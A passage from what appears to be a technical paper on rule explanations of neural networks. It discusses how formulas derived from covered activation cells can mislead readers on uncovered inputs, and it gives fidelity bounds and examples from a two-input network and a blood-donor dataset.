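People can misapply an explanation even when its limits are stated. In the two-input network, someone who learns "A and B" from the occupied cells and applies it everywhere will be wrong about the network on 38.3% of the square, compared with only 0.8% for someone who uses the same formula but declines to answer in cells 10 and 01.

In a 2018 user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort with Anchors' rules than with linear explanations or no explanation. This supports using rules that state their conditions. A reader of "if the credit score is at most 649, then bad loan" can see that the rule does not apply to a score of 700.

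The result does not apply directly to formulas taken from cells, because readers usually cannot see a cell's limits. The formula "A and B" does not show that it was derived from cells 00 and 11, and it gives an unqualified "no" for (0.9, 0.1). A suitable experiment would show participants inputs from both covered and uncovered cells and let them answer "cannot tell". It would report how often participants made predictions for inputs in uncovered cells and how often those predictions were wrong. Precision alone could look good if few test inputs fell outside the covered cells.

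### What a reader can conclude about a new case

If a program has confirmed that a new input is in a covered cell, a formula with a proved error limit, such as Schmitt's, can justify a firm conclusion unless the network's score is close to the threshold. Without such a limit, the reader has only f, the average fidelity measured in the covered cells, and fidelity may be much lower than f near a decision boundary.

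A formula's high fidelity in other cells is no evidence that it is faithful for an input in an uncovered cell. The reader should disregard the formula for that input unless someone has tested it in that cell or computed the network's affine map there.

Often the reader does not know which cell the input is in. Partial coverage then supports only the claim that the formula will match the network on at least a share C·f of inputs from the source on which C and f were measured. For the two-input network under the uniform distribution, this lower bound is 49.2%, which is no reason to rely on the formula. For the blood donors, the bound would be at most 85.7%, and it would apply only to people like those in the training data.

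To check which units an input activates, a program must run at least the network's hidden layers, and it can then compute the decision as well. The check therefore helps guard against a wrong explanation of a decision already made, but it is less useful to a doctor or loan officer who wants to predict the decision without the network.

Such a reader needs the explanation to include the limits of the cell. This can take fewer conditions than the number of units suggests, because many inequalities follow from the others. In Xu and colleagues' 20-unit example, four inequalities were enough to define one of the cells. For cell 11 of the two-input network, the full statement would be: "If x1 and x2 both exceed 0.5, the network gives yes exactly when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.125. This explanation does not cover other inputs."
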